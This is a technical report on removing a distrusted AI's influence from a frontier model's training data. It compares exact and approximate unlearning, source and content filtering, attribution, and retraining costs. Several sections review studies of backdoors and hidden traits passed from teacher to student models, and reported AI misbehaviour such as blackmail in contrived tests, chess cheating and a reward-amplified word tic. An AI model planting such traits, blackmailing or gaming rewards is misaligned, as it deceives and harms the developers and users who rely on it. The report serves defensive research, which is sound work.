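# Removing a distrusted AI's training data from a frontier model: exact and approximate machine unlearning compared

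## When a distrusted AI wrote part of a model's training data

Machine unlearning is the attempt to remove the influence of particular training data from a model that has already learned from it. In *We Should Distinguish Unlearning From Untraining*, Triantafillou, Humayun and colleagues (2026) trace the term to 2015 and attribute most of the early work to privacy rules such as the European Union's. Those rules let people ask a company to erase their records, but erasing records from a database does not change a model already trained on them.

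Large language models have created a different need for unlearning. Much of what they learn from now comes from earlier AI models, which write documents for them and grade their answers. Suppose a developer discovers that one of those earlier models was untrustworthy, perhaps because someone had planted a hidden behaviour in it or because it slanted its answers in a way that nobody noticed at the time. The developer can easily switch that model off, but its output remains in the training data of every successor, and the successors may carry whatever they learned from it.

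### How a language model learns

A language model handles text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words, usually four or five characters long in English. It takes in tokens and calculates a probability for each possible next token. The model's weights, or parameters, are the numbers that determine the result of this calculation. Many recent models use only some of their weights for each token, so their developers give two sizes. *Nemotron 3 Ultra* (2026), from the chip maker NVIDIA, describes a model with 550 billion parameters, of which 55 billion are active for each token.

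Training starts from random weights and improves them in small steps. At each step the software runs the model on a batch of text and computes the loss, a number that is high when the model gave low probability to the tokens that really came next. It then computes the gradient: for every weight, how steeply the loss would rise if that weight went up a little. Every weight moves a short way in the opposite direction:

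$$\theta_{t+1} = \theta_t - \eta\,\nabla L(\theta_t; B_t)$$

Here $\theta_t$ stands for the weights at step $t$, $B_t$ for the batch, $L$ for the loss, $\nabla L$ for its gradient and $\eta$ for the step size. (Real optimizers also track quantities such as running averages of past gradients.) This procedure doesn't keep each document's contribution separate. The gradient at step $t$ depends on the weights at step $t$, which depend on every earlier batch. A document in an early batch therefore also changes what the model learns from later ones, so developers can't simply subtract its contribution afterwards.

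Developers repeat this over several stages. The K2 Team at Mohamed bin Zayed University of Artificial Intelligence describes these in unusual detail in *K2-Horizon* (2026), its report on six models released with their data. Pretraining comes first and takes most of the computing. The model learns to predict the next token across web pages, code, scientific papers and much else. The largest K2-Horizon model trained on 15.1 trillion tokens this way, then on another 1.9 trillion of more carefully chosen text. In supervised fine-tuning, the model learns to imitate demonstrations, typically prompts with good answers attached. This stage took 330 billion tokens. In reinforcement learning, the model attempts a task, a program or another AI scores the attempts, and the update makes high-scoring behaviour more likely. Fine-tuning and reinforcement learning together are called post-training.

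### Where AI output gets in

AI-written text enters pretraining as synthetic documents. *BeyondWeb* (2025), a study of how to make such documents, distinguishes between writing from scratch and rephrasing, in which a model rewrites an existing web page. Rephrasing costs less and gives broader coverage, and it produces most of the synthetic text in some of the biggest efforts. For Trinity Large, an open-weight model from the company Arcee AI, a data supplier generated over 8 trillion synthetic tokens. About 6.5 trillion of them were rephrased web text, according to *Arcee Trinity Large Technical Report* (Sirovatka, Jaghouar and colleagues, 2026). The supplier's models turned pages into questions and answers, gave them a more instructional tone, or made them more information-dense.

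Post-training depends on AI output even more visibly. In its model card for Nemotron 3 Ultra, NVIDIA (2026) lists 226 datasets and, for many of them, the AI that produced the text. GLM-5 generated about 1.3 million fine-tuning conversations, and a second AI picked the best of four candidates. Eleven models contributed to a set of synthetic "human preference" data. Preference data record which of several answers is better, and developers use them to train a reward model, an AI that grades answers during reinforcement learning. NVIDIA also trained Nemotron 3 Ultra on its own attempts, with token-by-token guidance from more than ten specialised teacher models.

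A distrusted AI's influence is harder to trace when it contributed grades or guidance. A grade is a number attached to text that the student model wrote itself, so an AI can shape its successor without any of its own sentences entering the training set. A search for the AI's writing would miss this influence.

Two further reports give enough detail to estimate the AI-written share. *Nemotron 3 Super* (2026), on a smaller NVIDIA model, breaks the pretraining mix into categories. Synthetic web text and synthetic fine-tuning-style data together make up about 48% of the first 20 trillion tokens and 44% of the last 5 trillion. *Solar Open Technical Report* (2026) describes a model built around Korean, which has far less good training text than English. Its developer filled part of the shortage with synthetic data.

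| Report | Pretraining tokens | Tokens that AI wrote or rephrased | Rough share |
|---|---|---|---|
| *K2-Horizon*, four of the six models | 22 trillion | about 10 trillion | 45% |
| *Nemotron 3 Super* | 25 trillion | about 12 trillion | 48% |
| Sirovatka and colleagues, on Trinity Large | 17 trillion, from a mix of 20 trillion | over 8 trillion generated | about 40%, if all of it went into the mix |
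| *Solar Open Technical Report* | 19.7 trillion | 4.5 trillion generated | 23% overall, up to 64% in later phases |

I calculated some of these shares from the developers' own totals, and the developers do not all count synthetic data the same way. A rephrased page, for instance, counts as entirely synthetic even though a person supplied its facts.

 

All four developers release their models' weights, but the share is harder to determine for the leading closed models. *BeyondWeb* notes that OpenAI highlighted synthetic data as a key innovation in developing GPT-5, but gives no figure. Even NVIDIA's long list has gaps. The card marks the size of many synthetic datasets, and the AI that generated some of them, as "Undisclosed", and it lists "Unknown" for several datasets from outside firms.

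A single AI can contribute a large amount of a model's training data. Microsoft's phi-4 wrote or reworked four of the pretraining sets for which NVIDIA states a size. Together they contain about 634 billion tokens, or about 4% of the 14.8 trillion on the model card. A developer can also train on the output of an AI it never ran by using data that another developer published. NVIDIA published much of its pretraining data, and *Motif 3* (2026) reports that such data make up about 70% of another model's 12.5 trillion tokens.

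### What counts as removal

The forget set is the training data whose influence the developer wants to remove, and the retain set is the rest. The natural standard for unlearning is a model trained from scratch on the retain set alone. Two such training runs never give identical weights, because training involves random choices such as the starting weights and the order of the batches. We therefore compare the distributions of models that unlearning and retraining produce, meaning which models each procedure could produce and how likely each one is.

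Exact unlearning produces a model with the same distribution as one trained without the forget set. Certified unlearning produces a model that is provably close to that, within stated bounds. Triantafillou and colleagues give the standard definition, which Neel and colleagues proposed in 2021 and which borrows from differential privacy, a theory of how much one person's data can affect a published result. Let $D$ be the full training set and $S$ the forget set, so that $D \setminus S$ is the retain set. Let $A$ be the training procedure and $U$ the unlearning procedure, which starts from the trained model $A(D)$ and may consult $S$ and $D$. Then $U$ achieves $(\varepsilon, \delta)$-unlearning if, for every dataset $D$, every forget set $S$ within it and every set $R$ of possible weights, both of these hold:

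$$\Pr[A(D \setminus S) \in R] \le e^{\varepsilon}\,\Pr[U(A(D), S, D) \in R] + \delta$$

$$\Pr[U(A(D), S, D) \in R] \le e^{\varepsilon}\,\Pr[A(D \setminus S) \in R] + \delta$$

$\Pr$ is the probability over the random choices in training and unlearning. $\varepsilon$ (epsilon) limits the ratio between the two probabilities, and $\delta$ (delta) allows a small extra difference. When both are zero, the unlearning is exact.

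Let $R$ be the set of weights that give a model a particular bad habit, and suppose that 1% of retrained models would have the habit by chance. With $\varepsilon = 1$ and a negligible $\delta$, at most 2.7% of unlearned models can have it. With $\varepsilon = 10$, the multiplier is about 22,000, so the bound is above 100% and the certificate guarantees nothing about the habit.

Approximate unlearning changes a trained model to resemble one trained without the forget set, but with no proof that it does. Much of the literature also calls certified methods approximate, but methods that come with a proof are different enough to deserve their own name. Retrain equivalence is the behavioural version of the goal, in which the unlearned model acts as a model retrained on the retain set would. The unlearned model need not fail on the forget set, because, as Triantafillou and colleagues point out,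 a retrained model may get many of those examples right by generalising from the other data. They call this goal "untraining" and distinguish it from removing a whole behaviour wherever the model learned it.

For large models, the retrained model used as the standard of comparison is mostly hypothetical. Qiu, Tan and colleagues (2025), in *A Survey on Unlearning in Large Language Models*, consider full retraining generally infeasible and accept a looser goal, that the model no longer memorises the forget set and keeps everything else. Lizzo and Heck (2026), in *Unlearning in LLMs*, judge that the early methods, including exact ones, generally fail at modern scale.

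### An invented example

This report compares the methods using a hypothetical model with 200 billion active parameters, trained on 20 trillion tokens, 2 trillion of which a single distrusted AI wrote. The figures are illustrative, though the total token count matches Nemotron 3 Ultra's. The distrusted AI's share, a tenth, is more than twice phi-4's share of NVIDIA's data but well below the total AI-written share in any of the four reports above. The example counts only text the distrusted AI wrote and excludes any grades it gave.

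In Case A, the distrusted AI's data entered only in post-training, so a clean version of the model existed at the end of pretraining. Two trillion tokens is far more than the 330 billion used to fine-tune the largest K2-Horizon model, but the amount is kept fixed so that the cases differ only in where the data entered training.

In Case B, the distrusted AI's data are spread evenly through pretraining. NVIDIA trained Nemotron 3 Super in batches of about 25 million tokens. With batches of that size, the invented model would go through roughly 800,000 updates, and each one, including the first, would use about 2.5 million tokens from the distrusted AI.

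In Case C, the developer labelled the AI's data from the start and confined the data's influence to separate parts of the model. The developer must have done this before it had any reason to distrust the AI.

### An unusual forget set

Most unlearning requests are small and concern a specific subject. Qiu and colleagues describe requests to forget particular passages, and requests to forget everything about an entity, such as a person or a book, or about something more abstract, such as a bias. Researchers have tried to make models forget the Harry Potter novels, which run to a little over a million words, but the hypothetical forget set is about a million times as long.

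In Case B, the distrusted AI wrote about tax law, Python and medieval history, and so did the people and other AIs behind the retain set. Its data are spread throughout training and across many topics, so a method that works by locating what a model knows about one topic has no single topic to locate. Where the AI rephrased web pages, the facts came from the original authors, and the original pages may well remain in the retain set. What the AI added is harder to identify, because it lies in the wording, the emphasis and the way the AI reasoned from one step to the next.

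Some of what the distrusted AI added will be useful, so the looser goal of keeping everything else conflicts with retrain equivalence. *Nemotron 3 Ultra* reports that when NVIDIA trained a partly trained copy of a smaller model on another 100 billion tokens that included its legal datasets, many of them AI-written, the average score on a set of legal tasks rose from 64.6 to 74.7. A model retrained without such data would probably lose much of that gain. An unlearned model that kept all of it would be more useful than the retrained model but would match it less closely.

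Then there are traits, by which I mean

 habits and leanings as opposed to facts. While auditing its synthetic post-training data, NVIDIA found that some teacher models occasionally produced reasoning and answers that favoured particular political entities or promoted nationalistic narratives. It removed the examples that matched a list of keywords and text patterns. The finding shows that a slant can get from an AI into the data it writes, on subjects where nobody asked for one. Whether a successor then acquires the slant is a separate question, which the audit did not test. And a keyword filter catches slogans. An AI that leaned on its examples more quietly, through what it chose to mention or leave out, would pass straight through.

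## Deciding what must be removed and finding it

A developer that distrusts an AI could try to undo the effect of every document the AI wrote, or to remove any bad trait those documents passed on. A method can succeed at one and fail at the other, so the developer has to choose a goal before it picks a technique.

### Documents or traits

Triantafillou and colleagues give the two aims separate names. *Untraining* a forget set $S$ is the retraining goal already described, $A(D \setminus S)$. *Unlearning*, in the narrower sense they propose, starts from a behaviour. Let $S^{\text{full}}$ be every example in the training set that shows the behaviour. The developer usually holds only some of these examples, the forget set $S \subseteq S^{\text{full}}$, and wants a model indistinguishable from

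$$A(D \setminus S^{\text{full}})$$

The method therefore has to generalise, from the examples someone pointed out to the ones nobody did.

They illustrate the difference with a training set of simple shapes that has plenty of circles and only a few stars. The forget set contains two circles and one star, and the original model gets every shape right. After perfect untraining, the model still gets the two circles right, because it can learn about circles from the remaining ones, but gets the star wrong. After unlearning "being a circle or a star", it gets every circle and star wrong, including those outside the forget set, but still gets the other shapes right.

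Most of what a distrusted AI wrote resembles text from other sources. Its explanation of income tax is like thousands of others, and a model that never saw it would explain income tax about as well. Untraining should remove habits peculiar to that AI, which the model probably wouldn't have learned from other data.

The two aims coincide when the forget set contains every training example of the behaviour. For a distrusted AI, this requires that the trait came from that AI alone and that the developer found all of the AI's data. Either condition can fail. NVIDIA's audit found a political slant in the output of several teacher models, so a developer that removed only one such teacher's documents would still have a model that had learned from the others. On incomplete searches, Triantafillou and colleagues cite 2024 work by Goel and colleagues in which algorithms built for untraining failed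 catastrophically when given only part of the corrupted data.

The documents are usually the better target, because to remove a behaviour, a developer must be able to name it and show examples. Developers often start to distrust an AI before they can do that. They learn that someone tampered with it, or catch it misbehaving once, and don't know what else it passed on. The set of documents is defined by who wrote them, so a developer can specify it without knowing which behaviours to look for. However, this also makes everything useful the AI taught part of the target.

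Yoon, Jun and No (2026), in *Position*, want to reserve the term "machine unlearning" for deleting a precisely specified dataset, judged against a model retrained without it. They would file other goals under names such as suppression, editing or alignment. Triantafillou's group draws the same distinction but uses "unlearning" for those other goals. In an example close to the case of the distrusted AI, Yoon, Jun and No describe a developer that trains a model, without permission, on mathematical reasoning written by another company's AI and later has to remove it. A model that only refuses the questions in that dataset would pass many current tests while keeping the reasoning skill it had gained. Under the retraining standard, it must also lose that skill to the extent that a retrained model would lack it.

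They accept that nobody will retrain a frontier model just for comparison, and suggest openly stating a proxy, such as the strongest checkpoint from before the data was added. Case A has such a checkpoint, the model at the end of pretraining, but Case B doesn't, because the first batch already contained the distrusted AI's text.

### Contributions that are not documents

Cao and Yang, who coined the term "unlearning", wanted systems that could forget data "and their lineages", meaning everything computed from the data. The lineage of a distrusted AI's data causes the most trouble, because an AI does much more in a modern training pipeline than write documents.

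| What the distrusted AI did | What it leaves in the training data | Can a method that removes rows reach it? |
|---|---|---|
| Wrote a document or an answer | The row itself | Yes |
| Rephrased a web page | A row with a person's facts in the AI's wording | Yes, and the original page can go back in |
| Drafted text that a person then edited | A row that may carry only the person's name | Only if someone kept the draft history |
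| Graded a student model's answers | A number or a set of probabilities attached to the student's own text | Partly: the graded episodes can go, but later episodes came from a student those grades had already changed |
| Chose which documents to keep | Nothing in the rows that remain | No |
| Trained another model, which then wrote data | Rows under the other model's name | Only if the developer traces them back and decides that they count |

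An experiment with very small models suggests that grades alone can pass on a trait. In *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026) fine-tuned a teacher model on synthetic documents that presented one animal, such as the bear, as people's favourite. A student model then read the first 64 tokens of an ordinary document and wrote its own continuation. The teacher only supplied its probabilities for the next token at each position, and training moved the student's probabilities towards them. Although the researchers screened out text that mentioned the animal, the students came to favour it. In a similar setup, a few hundred distinct samples, reused many times, produced about 90% of the effect of 20,000 samples.

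This guidance contains much more information than the single score per answer that a reward model gives, so the result probably overstates what ordinary grades can do. Part of the mechanism is also overt, because the teacher's probabilities include those for the word "bear" even when the word never appears in the text. Removing animal names from the calculation sharply reduced the transfer, and nearly eliminated it between two models of different sizes.

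Selection is harder still to undo. Feng, Springer and colleagues (2026), in *Regularization Amplifies Subliminal Learning*, studied a technique called logit-linear selection, which Aden-Ali and colleagues had introduced earlier in the year. It starts from an existing set of preference pairs, each with a prompt $p$, a preferred answer $r^+$ and a rejected answer $r^-$. An AI $\pi$ scores each pair twice, once with an instruction $s$ such as "You really love owls" and once without:

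$$w = \big[\log \pi(r^+ \mid p, s) - \log \pi(r^- \mid p, s)\big] - \big[\log \pi(r^+ \mid p) - \log \pi(r^- \mid p)\big]$$

A high $w$ means the instruction pushes the AI towards the answer people already preferred. The researchers kept only high-scoring pairs and trained students on them, using the same small model as scorer and student. The students wrote about owls more often, although the strength of the effect varied with the dataset and training settings.

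The scoring AI had written none of those pairs, so deleting them would discard harmless text without restoring the pairs the AI had rejected. The retraining standard $A(D \setminus S)$ doesn't fit this case, because the clean alternative is a training set that a different filter would have chosen, and some documents in that set were never in $D$. A developer can rebuild that set only if it kept the rejected material.

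### The goblins

OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) documents a real trait that began with how a model's outputs were graded and then spread into training data. After GPT-5.1 launched in November 2025, users complained that the model was oddly overfamiliar. OpenAI checked for verbal tics, and a safety researcher who had seen a few "goblins" and "gremlins" asked to include those words. Use of "goblin" in ChatGPT had risen by 175% since the launch, and "gremlin" by 52%. The increase didn't look alarming, and OpenAI didn't pursue it at the time.

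Mentions of the creatures increased with GPT-5.4. This time the analysis showed that they were concentrated among users who had chosen the "Nerdy" personality, an optional setting that instructed the model to use playful language. Nerdy accounted for 2.5% of ChatGPT's responses and 66.7% of its mentions of "goblin", so the word appeared nearly 80 times as often in Nerdy responses as in others.

The instructions explained only part of this. OpenAI used Codex, its coding agent, to compare reinforcement learning outputs that contained the creature words with outputs from the same tasks that didn't. The reward signal that the company had built to encourage the Nerdy personality stood out. In 76.2% of the datasets, it had the unintended effect of scoring answers with "goblin" or "gremlin" above answers to the same problem without them.

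The reward applied only under the Nerdy setting, but as training went on, mentions rose by nearly the same proportion in samples without the Nerdy instructions. OpenAI describes a feedback loop: the reward favoured a playful style, some of the rewarded answers contained the tic, the model produced the tic more often, and its answers then went into the data for supervised fine-tuning, which reinforced the tic further. When the company searched GPT-5.5's fine-tuning data, it found many examples with goblins and gremlins, and a closer look also turned up raccoons, trolls, ogres and pigeons.

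OpenAI retired the Nerdy personality in March 2026, removed the reward signal, and filtered training data that contained the creature words. But GPT-5.5 had started training before anyone found the cause. Although it never shipped with the Nerdy personality, it mentioned goblins more than GPT-5.4 had. For Codex, OpenAI resorted to instructing the model to avoid mentioning such creatures.

A developer with a distrusted AI would face most of the same problems, including a successor already in training, but would find it harder to search for the affected data and trace its source. Goblins are easy to search for, and even so the filter had to allow for legitimate uses, since most mentions of frogs turned out to be legitimate. The source was OpenAI's own reward signal, whose scores the company could look up and compare. If a developer had deleted every goblin document but kept that reward, new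 ones would soon have appeared.

### Traits that the data don't mention

A word filter works on goblins because the trait appears in the data as a word. In July 2025 Cloud and colleagues described subliminal learning, in which a model picks up a trait from data that show no trace of it. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (Nief, Fu and colleagues, 2026) describes the experimental design. A teacher model receives an instruction to love cats and then continues lists of random-looking numbers. A filter removes any reply that contains anything but numbers in the right format. A student model, which has not seen the instruction, trains on the remaining replies. When asked for its favourite animal, the student often answers "cat".

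Cloud's group found the effect reliably in OpenAI's GPT-4o and GPT-4.1, fine-tuned through the company's service, but less consistently in Qwen2.5-7B, an open model from Alibaba. The effect appeared to require a teacher and student from the same base model, and did not occur when, for instance, GPT-4.1 taught a Qwen model. The group offered a theoretical explanation. If two models start from the same weights, a training step towards imitating the teacher's outputs, on any subject, also moves the student's weights in the teacher's direction.

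In *Beyond Owls*, Dubiński, Sztyber-Betley and colleagues (2026) tested traits that would worry a developer more than a liking for cats, again with a teacher and student from the same base model. They trained a teacher to answer in French whenever a prompt contained a woman's name, which is a simple backdoor, and had it produce number sequences. A student trained on the teacher's probabilities for those sequences answered in French on 23.5% of prompts with women's names and on none with men's names. In another test, students trained on numbers from a teacher that cheated at computer chess attempted to cheat in 58.3% of games, compared with 10.9% for the untouched model.

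Nief and colleagues doubted that any of this would matter outside the laboratory. Most open experiments had used low-rank adaptation, or LoRA, a cheap form of fine-tuning that freezes each weight matrix $W_0$ and learns a small correction to it:

$$W = W_0 + \frac{\alpha}{r} BA$$

The matrices $B$ and $A$ are thin, and their shared inner dimension $r$, the rank, limits how many independent directions the correction can have; $\alpha$ sets its size. Subliminal learning was strongest at intermediate ranks and faded at very low and very high ones. The preference for cats transferred best at rank 8 and the preference for eagles at rank 64. The effect vanished under full fine-tuning, which updates all the weights and has no rank limit. The effect also depended on the opening instruction. A student trained and tested with Qwen's default instruction named the wolf 50.4% of the time at rank 32, but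 the same student tested without it named the wolf 12.9% of the time, not far above the 8.9% of an untrained model.

A developer can't rely on fine-tuning all of a model's weights to prevent transfer. Feng and colleagues noticed that Nief's group had compared all ranks at a single learning rate (the step size $\eta$), although low ranks need larger steps. When they tuned the learning rate for each rank, the inverted U disappeared, and transfer fell steadily from rank 1 to rank 256. With 25,800 examples, a rank-1 student named the cat 87% of the time and a fully fine-tuned one 3%, which agrees with Nief's result for full fine-tuning. But with 500,000 examples, the preference transferred strongly at every rank and under full fine-tuning. The examples had to be distinct, since forty passes over 10,000 examples produced less transfer at the higher ranks than two passes over 25,800.

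These figures are closer to an upper bound than to a forecast, because the researchers reported each student at the learning rate that gave the most transfer, and a developer would choose its learning rate for other reasons. Still, half a million examples is not many, given that GLM-5 alone supplied about 1.3 million conversations for Nemotron 3 Ultra.

The claim that the models must be related has also weakened, though not as much. Tang and colleagues ran the numbers experiment on pairs of small open models that differed in only one respect, and counted how often a student's preference was stronger than that of every comparison student trained on neutral numbers.

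| Teacher and student | Runs above every comparison student | Median rise in those runs |
|---|---|---|
| Same model | 97% | 35.3 points |
| Same starting weights, different data order | 47% | 6.0 points |
| Different starting weights and data order | 19% | 0.8 points |
| Different architecture (Pythia and OLMo) | 14% | 2.5 points |

The rises are in percentage points of probability for the favoured animal. Unrelated models can pass a preference through numbers, but the effect is usually tiny. Among the Pythia models, the largest cross-model effects often came after so much training that the student's general language ability had declined. The same study found transfer under full fine-tuning with the simplest optimizer. Preferences passed between different models more readily through guidance by probabilities than through numbers. With this guidance, the preference for bears passed in 26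 of 30 pairs of different models.

*Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (2026) offers a reason why traits transfer more readily between related models than unrelated ones. A steering vector is a direction that brings out a trait when added to a model's internal activations. The study found that a teacher's vector helped predict the teacher's output on subjects unrelated to the trait, so a student built on the same base can lower its loss by adopting that direction, and it acquires the trait as a result. Another model's vector helped less reliably. Traits that no steering vector could bring out, such as a love of raccoons, did not transfer.

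In Case A the distrusted AI may well have come from the same base model as its successor, because developers often build specialised teachers from a model they already have. A shared base model is the dangerous combination, and a content filter gives no protection there. In Case B the successor started from fresh random weights, so the strong form of transfer, which occurs between models with the same base, should not arise. Models also pick up little through transfer early in pretraining. In the experiments with probabilities, Tang and colleagues found almost no transfer to a Pythia model at step 2,000 of 143,000, but transfer was possible by step 4,000. Transfer through numbers stayed weak until much later. However, they tested this by pausing pretraining and fine-tuning the model at each point, and nobody has shown what two trillion tokens mixed through the whole run would do.

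A trait that can't be found in the training data may still be detectable in the weights of a model trained on it. *Subliminal Learning Crosses Modalities* (Amjith, Hamidieh and colleagues, 2026) describes a "weight lens" that identifies the subliminal trait from a single trained model's weights, and it worked for nearly every student tested. The traits were again simple, such as a preferred animal, but a developer who doesn't know what to look for would find such a tool more useful than another filter.

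### Filtering by content or by source

Most AI-written training data is ordinary prose rather than numbers, and traits can get past content filters there too, even between unrelated models. In the phantom transfer experiment, a teacher model with a secret fondness for something, such as the United Kingdom, answered everyday instructions. A second AI, told exactly what to look for, removed anything suspicious, but student models trained on the remaining answers still acquired the fondness. Feng and colleagues recount that later work found subtle traces in the data, which people and AI judges could often spot by reading it. The trait in this experiment was therefore probably carried by the meaning of the text, too faintly for the filter to catch, rather than by a hidden code.

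Google DeepMind's *Why do naive SFT filters for safety properties fail* (SFT is supervised fine-tuning) reports the same problem with the company's Gemini model. The researchers looked at habits that Gemini 3 Flash had and some other models lacked, including doubting that the year was 2026 and resorting to blackmail in a highly contrived test. They took 10,000 prompts from the training data of Olmo 3, an open model, and trained the Gemini base model on different sets of answers to them. Both of these habits appeared when the answers were written by Gemini 3.1 Pro, which came from a separate pretraining run, but not when they were the answers from Olmo's training data, which two other AIs had written.

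Next, the researchers looked for the examples responsible. For the date habit, these were the 734 prompts where an answer mentioned a date, and for blackmail, the 540 where an answer involved role-play. When they replaced Gemini's answers to those prompts with the other AIs' answers and kept Gemini's answers to everything else, the habit went away. When they deleted the prompts instead, almost nothing changed, because Gemini's remaining answers, on other subjects, were enough to produce the habit.

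Conmy (2026), in *Open distillation of hereditary traits*, reproduced this with open models from different families. Nemotron 3 Super, NVIDIA's smaller model, blackmailed in about 5% of trials of a similar test. Fine-tuning it on 20,000 answers from Google's Gemma 4, which blackmails almost every time, raised the rate to about 26%. Deleting the 844 role-play prompts left the rate at 26%, but having a third model rewrite the answers lowered it to 8.7%. Another test measured political censorship. Qwen3.5-9B denies many documented facts that embarrass the Chinese government, and a small Llama model trained on its answers began to do the same. A filter found only 4 answers out of 20,000 that touched on China. When trained without them, the Llama model still denied about 35% of the facts, compared with 1% before training.

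These results are strong evidence against filtering by content. A developer who searches the distrusted AI's two trillion tokens and removes only those that look bad will probably leave the trait in the model. It is sounder to filter by source, removing everything the AI wrote, even on subjects like tax law. The experiments also suggest then training the model on a trusted AI's answers to the same prompts. This goes beyond the retraining standard, since it adds data that neither the original model nor a retrained one saw, but it gives the model something to learn in place of what was deleted. Both studies concern fine-tuning on thousands of examples, so extending their results to pretraining is a guess, though a reasonable one.

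When a developer removes data by source, finding 99% of the AI's output may not be enough to remove some traits. Google DeepMind mixed the two sets of answers at random in varying proportions. Date confusion rose and fell smoothly with Gemini's share, so a developer who missed a tenth of the data might expect the model to keep roughly a tenth of a trait like that. But in one run, Gemini's answers to just 89 of 10,000 prompts, all involving refusals, were enough to increase blackmail.

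### Finding the data

Provenance records are the only direct way to filter by source. If a pipeline records which model produced each row at the time of generation, a database query can build the forget set. The records can also include information that no later search can recover, such as who gave each grade, which documents a filter rejected, and what a draft looked like before a person edited it. They fail mostly by having gaps, like those in NVIDIA's model card, and no developer has records for AI text that strangers posted on the web and a crawler later collected. Post-training data come in named sets from known teachers, which makes Case A fairly easy. Case C depends on labels by definition, though methods that confine data to separate parameters are meant to tolerate some missing labels.

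Without records, a developer could run a detector that estimates from style whether an AI wrote a passage. Most detectors only separate AI text from human text. Here perhaps half the training set is AI-written, and the developer needs to pick out one AI from a dozen that have often trained on each other's output. Error rates for that task on anything like a pretraining corpus are hard to find, but an example shows why they would need to be low. Suppose a detector caught 90% of the distrusted AI's text and wrongly flagged 5% of everything else. In Case B, it would find 1.8 trillion of the 2 trillion tokens and miss 200 billion. It would also flag 900 billion of the other 18 trillion tokens, which would make up a third of everything marked for deletion. The detector would presumably do worse than average on rephrased pages and edited drafts, because their style comes only partly from the AI.

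Searching for known content works no better, even when the target is as definite as a song. In *What to Forget in Unlearning?*, Jha, Allouah and colleagues (2026) asked how to assemble a forget set to stop a model reproducing particular songs or books. In one training corpus, runs of five words or more that match "Never Gonna Give You Up" cover 94.2% of the song and come from at least 147 documents. Elsewhere, the lyrics turned up in a Python file and a sandwich review. Matches can even predate the work. About a fifth of a recent song by The Weeknd was already in a corpus from before the song's release, because it quotes a poem from 1910.

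The researchers then built forget sets with a standard keyword search and ran an unlearning method on six models. On average, the models could reproduce 21% fewer passages from the works they were supposed to forget and 23% fewer from the works they were supposed to keep. A distrusted AI's output would be at least as scattered through the training data as these works, and there would be no lyrics to use as search terms.

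Training-data attribution takes another route and asks which examples caused a behaviour, whoever wrote them. In principle it could reach rows that records and detectors both miss. The usual definition of influence is counterfactual. Triantafillou and colleagues cite a version in which the influence of example $i$ on the model's answer to example $j$ is

$$\Pr_{f \sim A(D)}[f(x_j) = y_j] - \Pr_{f \sim A(D \setminus \{x_i\})}[f(x_j) = y_j]$$

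that is, how much likelier a correct answer $y_j$ to input $x_j$ becomes because $i$ was in the training set. Nobody can retrain once per document, so attribution methods estimate the difference, typically by checking whether the two examples' gradients point the same way. Most then add up the scores of single documents to predict what removing a whole group would do.

Adding up fails when documents resemble each other. Take away one of a thousand near-copies and nothing happens, so each scores close to zero, yet together they may be the entire cause. Min, Chen and Li (2026), in *GRASP*, correct for this. Let $u_i$ be the change to the weights that document $i$ contributes, and $w_i$ its weighting. The combined change from a group of documents $T$ is then

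$$v = \sum_{i \in T} w_i u_i$$

Write $g$ for the gradient of the loss on some test $e$, and $\eta$ for the step size. They show that the improvement on the test is at least

$$\eta\, (g \cdot v) - \tfrac{1}{2}\,\beta\, \eta^2 \lVert v \rVert^2$$

where $\beta$ limits how sharply the loss curves. The first term amounts to the familiar sum of single scores. The second grows with the length of $v$, so it subtracts more when the documents all push the weights the same way, as one AI's documents, alike in style, plausibly would.

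To test the method, they retrained a model on many different subsets of its data and compared the actual ranking of the results with the predicted one. A rank correlation of 1 would mean a perfect prediction, and 0 would mean no relation. GRASP averaged 0.361 over five benchmarks, compared with 0.174 for the best earlier method tested. This is real progress, but GRASP is still a weak guide to what to delete. The test model had 50 million parameters and a pool of 10 billion tokens. The invented model has 4,000 times as many active parameters and 2,000 times as much data. Jha and colleagues regard attribution for individual requests over trillions of tokens as an open problem.

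Case B would remain difficult even with better estimates. As Google DeepMind notes, attribution works well for behaviours that depend on a few examples but poorly for those that any large enough part of the data would produce, because removing a few examples has no effect and no example stands out. Attribution also needs a test $e$ that measures the trait, so the developer has to know what the trait is. It may help to check a suspicion about one particular batch of data, but it can't replace a record of who wrote what.

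## Retraining from scratch or from an earlier checkpoint

A developer that knows which documents the distrusted AI wrote can remove their influence by training the model again without them. The new model never learned from the forget set, so the developer doesn't have to prove that the set's influence is gone. However, any documents the search missed will be included again, and the developer has to pay for a second training run. The cost depends mainly on when the AI's data first entered training.

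### The cost of a second run

Running a model on one token takes about two operations per active parameter, a multiplication and an addition. Computing the gradient takes about four more. For $P$ active parameters and $n$ tokens, the total is therefore about

$$C \approx 6Pn$$

The hypothetical model's original run took $6 \times (2 \times 10^{11}) \times (2 \times 10^{13}) = 2.4 \times 10^{25}$ operations. Removing a tenth of the data leaves 18 trillion tokens, and retraining on those would take $2.16 \times 10^{25}$ operations, only a tenth fewer.

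Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, convert operations into money for the research group Epoch AI:

$$\text{cost} = \frac{C}{\text{peak speed} \times \text{utilisation} \times 3600} \times \text{price per GPU-hour}$$

GPUs are the chips used to train these models, and utilisation is the share of a GPU's peak speed that goes into useful arithmetic. Denain and Wu assume a peak of $9.89 \times 10^{14}$ operations per second, a utilisation of 15% to 35% and a price of $1.50 to $3.00 per GPU-hour. The table uses 25% and $2.25, and shows the costs for the cheapest and most expensive combinations in brackets.

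| Job | Operations | GPU-hours | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original run, 20 trillion tokens | 2.4 × 10²⁵ | 27 million | $61 million ($29–135 million) |
| Retraining on 18 trillion tokens | 2.16 × 10²⁵ | 24 million | $55 million ($26–121 million) |
| Training on 2 trillion replacement tokens | 2.4 × 10²⁴ | 2.7 million | $6 million ($3–13 million) |
| Fine-tuning again on 330 billion tokens | 4 × 10²³ | 0.4 million | $1 million ($0.5–2 million) |

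With 10,000 GPUs, retraining would take about 100 days.

These figures may be a little high, judging by real training runs. O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Ignorance*, trained models with 6.9 billion parameters on 550 billion tokens, using about 15,600 GPU-hours per run. By the rule above, that is a utilisation of about 41%, which would lower the retraining cost to between $22 million and $45 million. However, they used only 128 GPUs, and larger clusters are usually harder to keep busy. They also measured 8.32 operations per parameter per token instead of 6, mostly because their software recomputed intermediate results to save memory. The 41% already accounts for this extra work because it counts only the useful operations.

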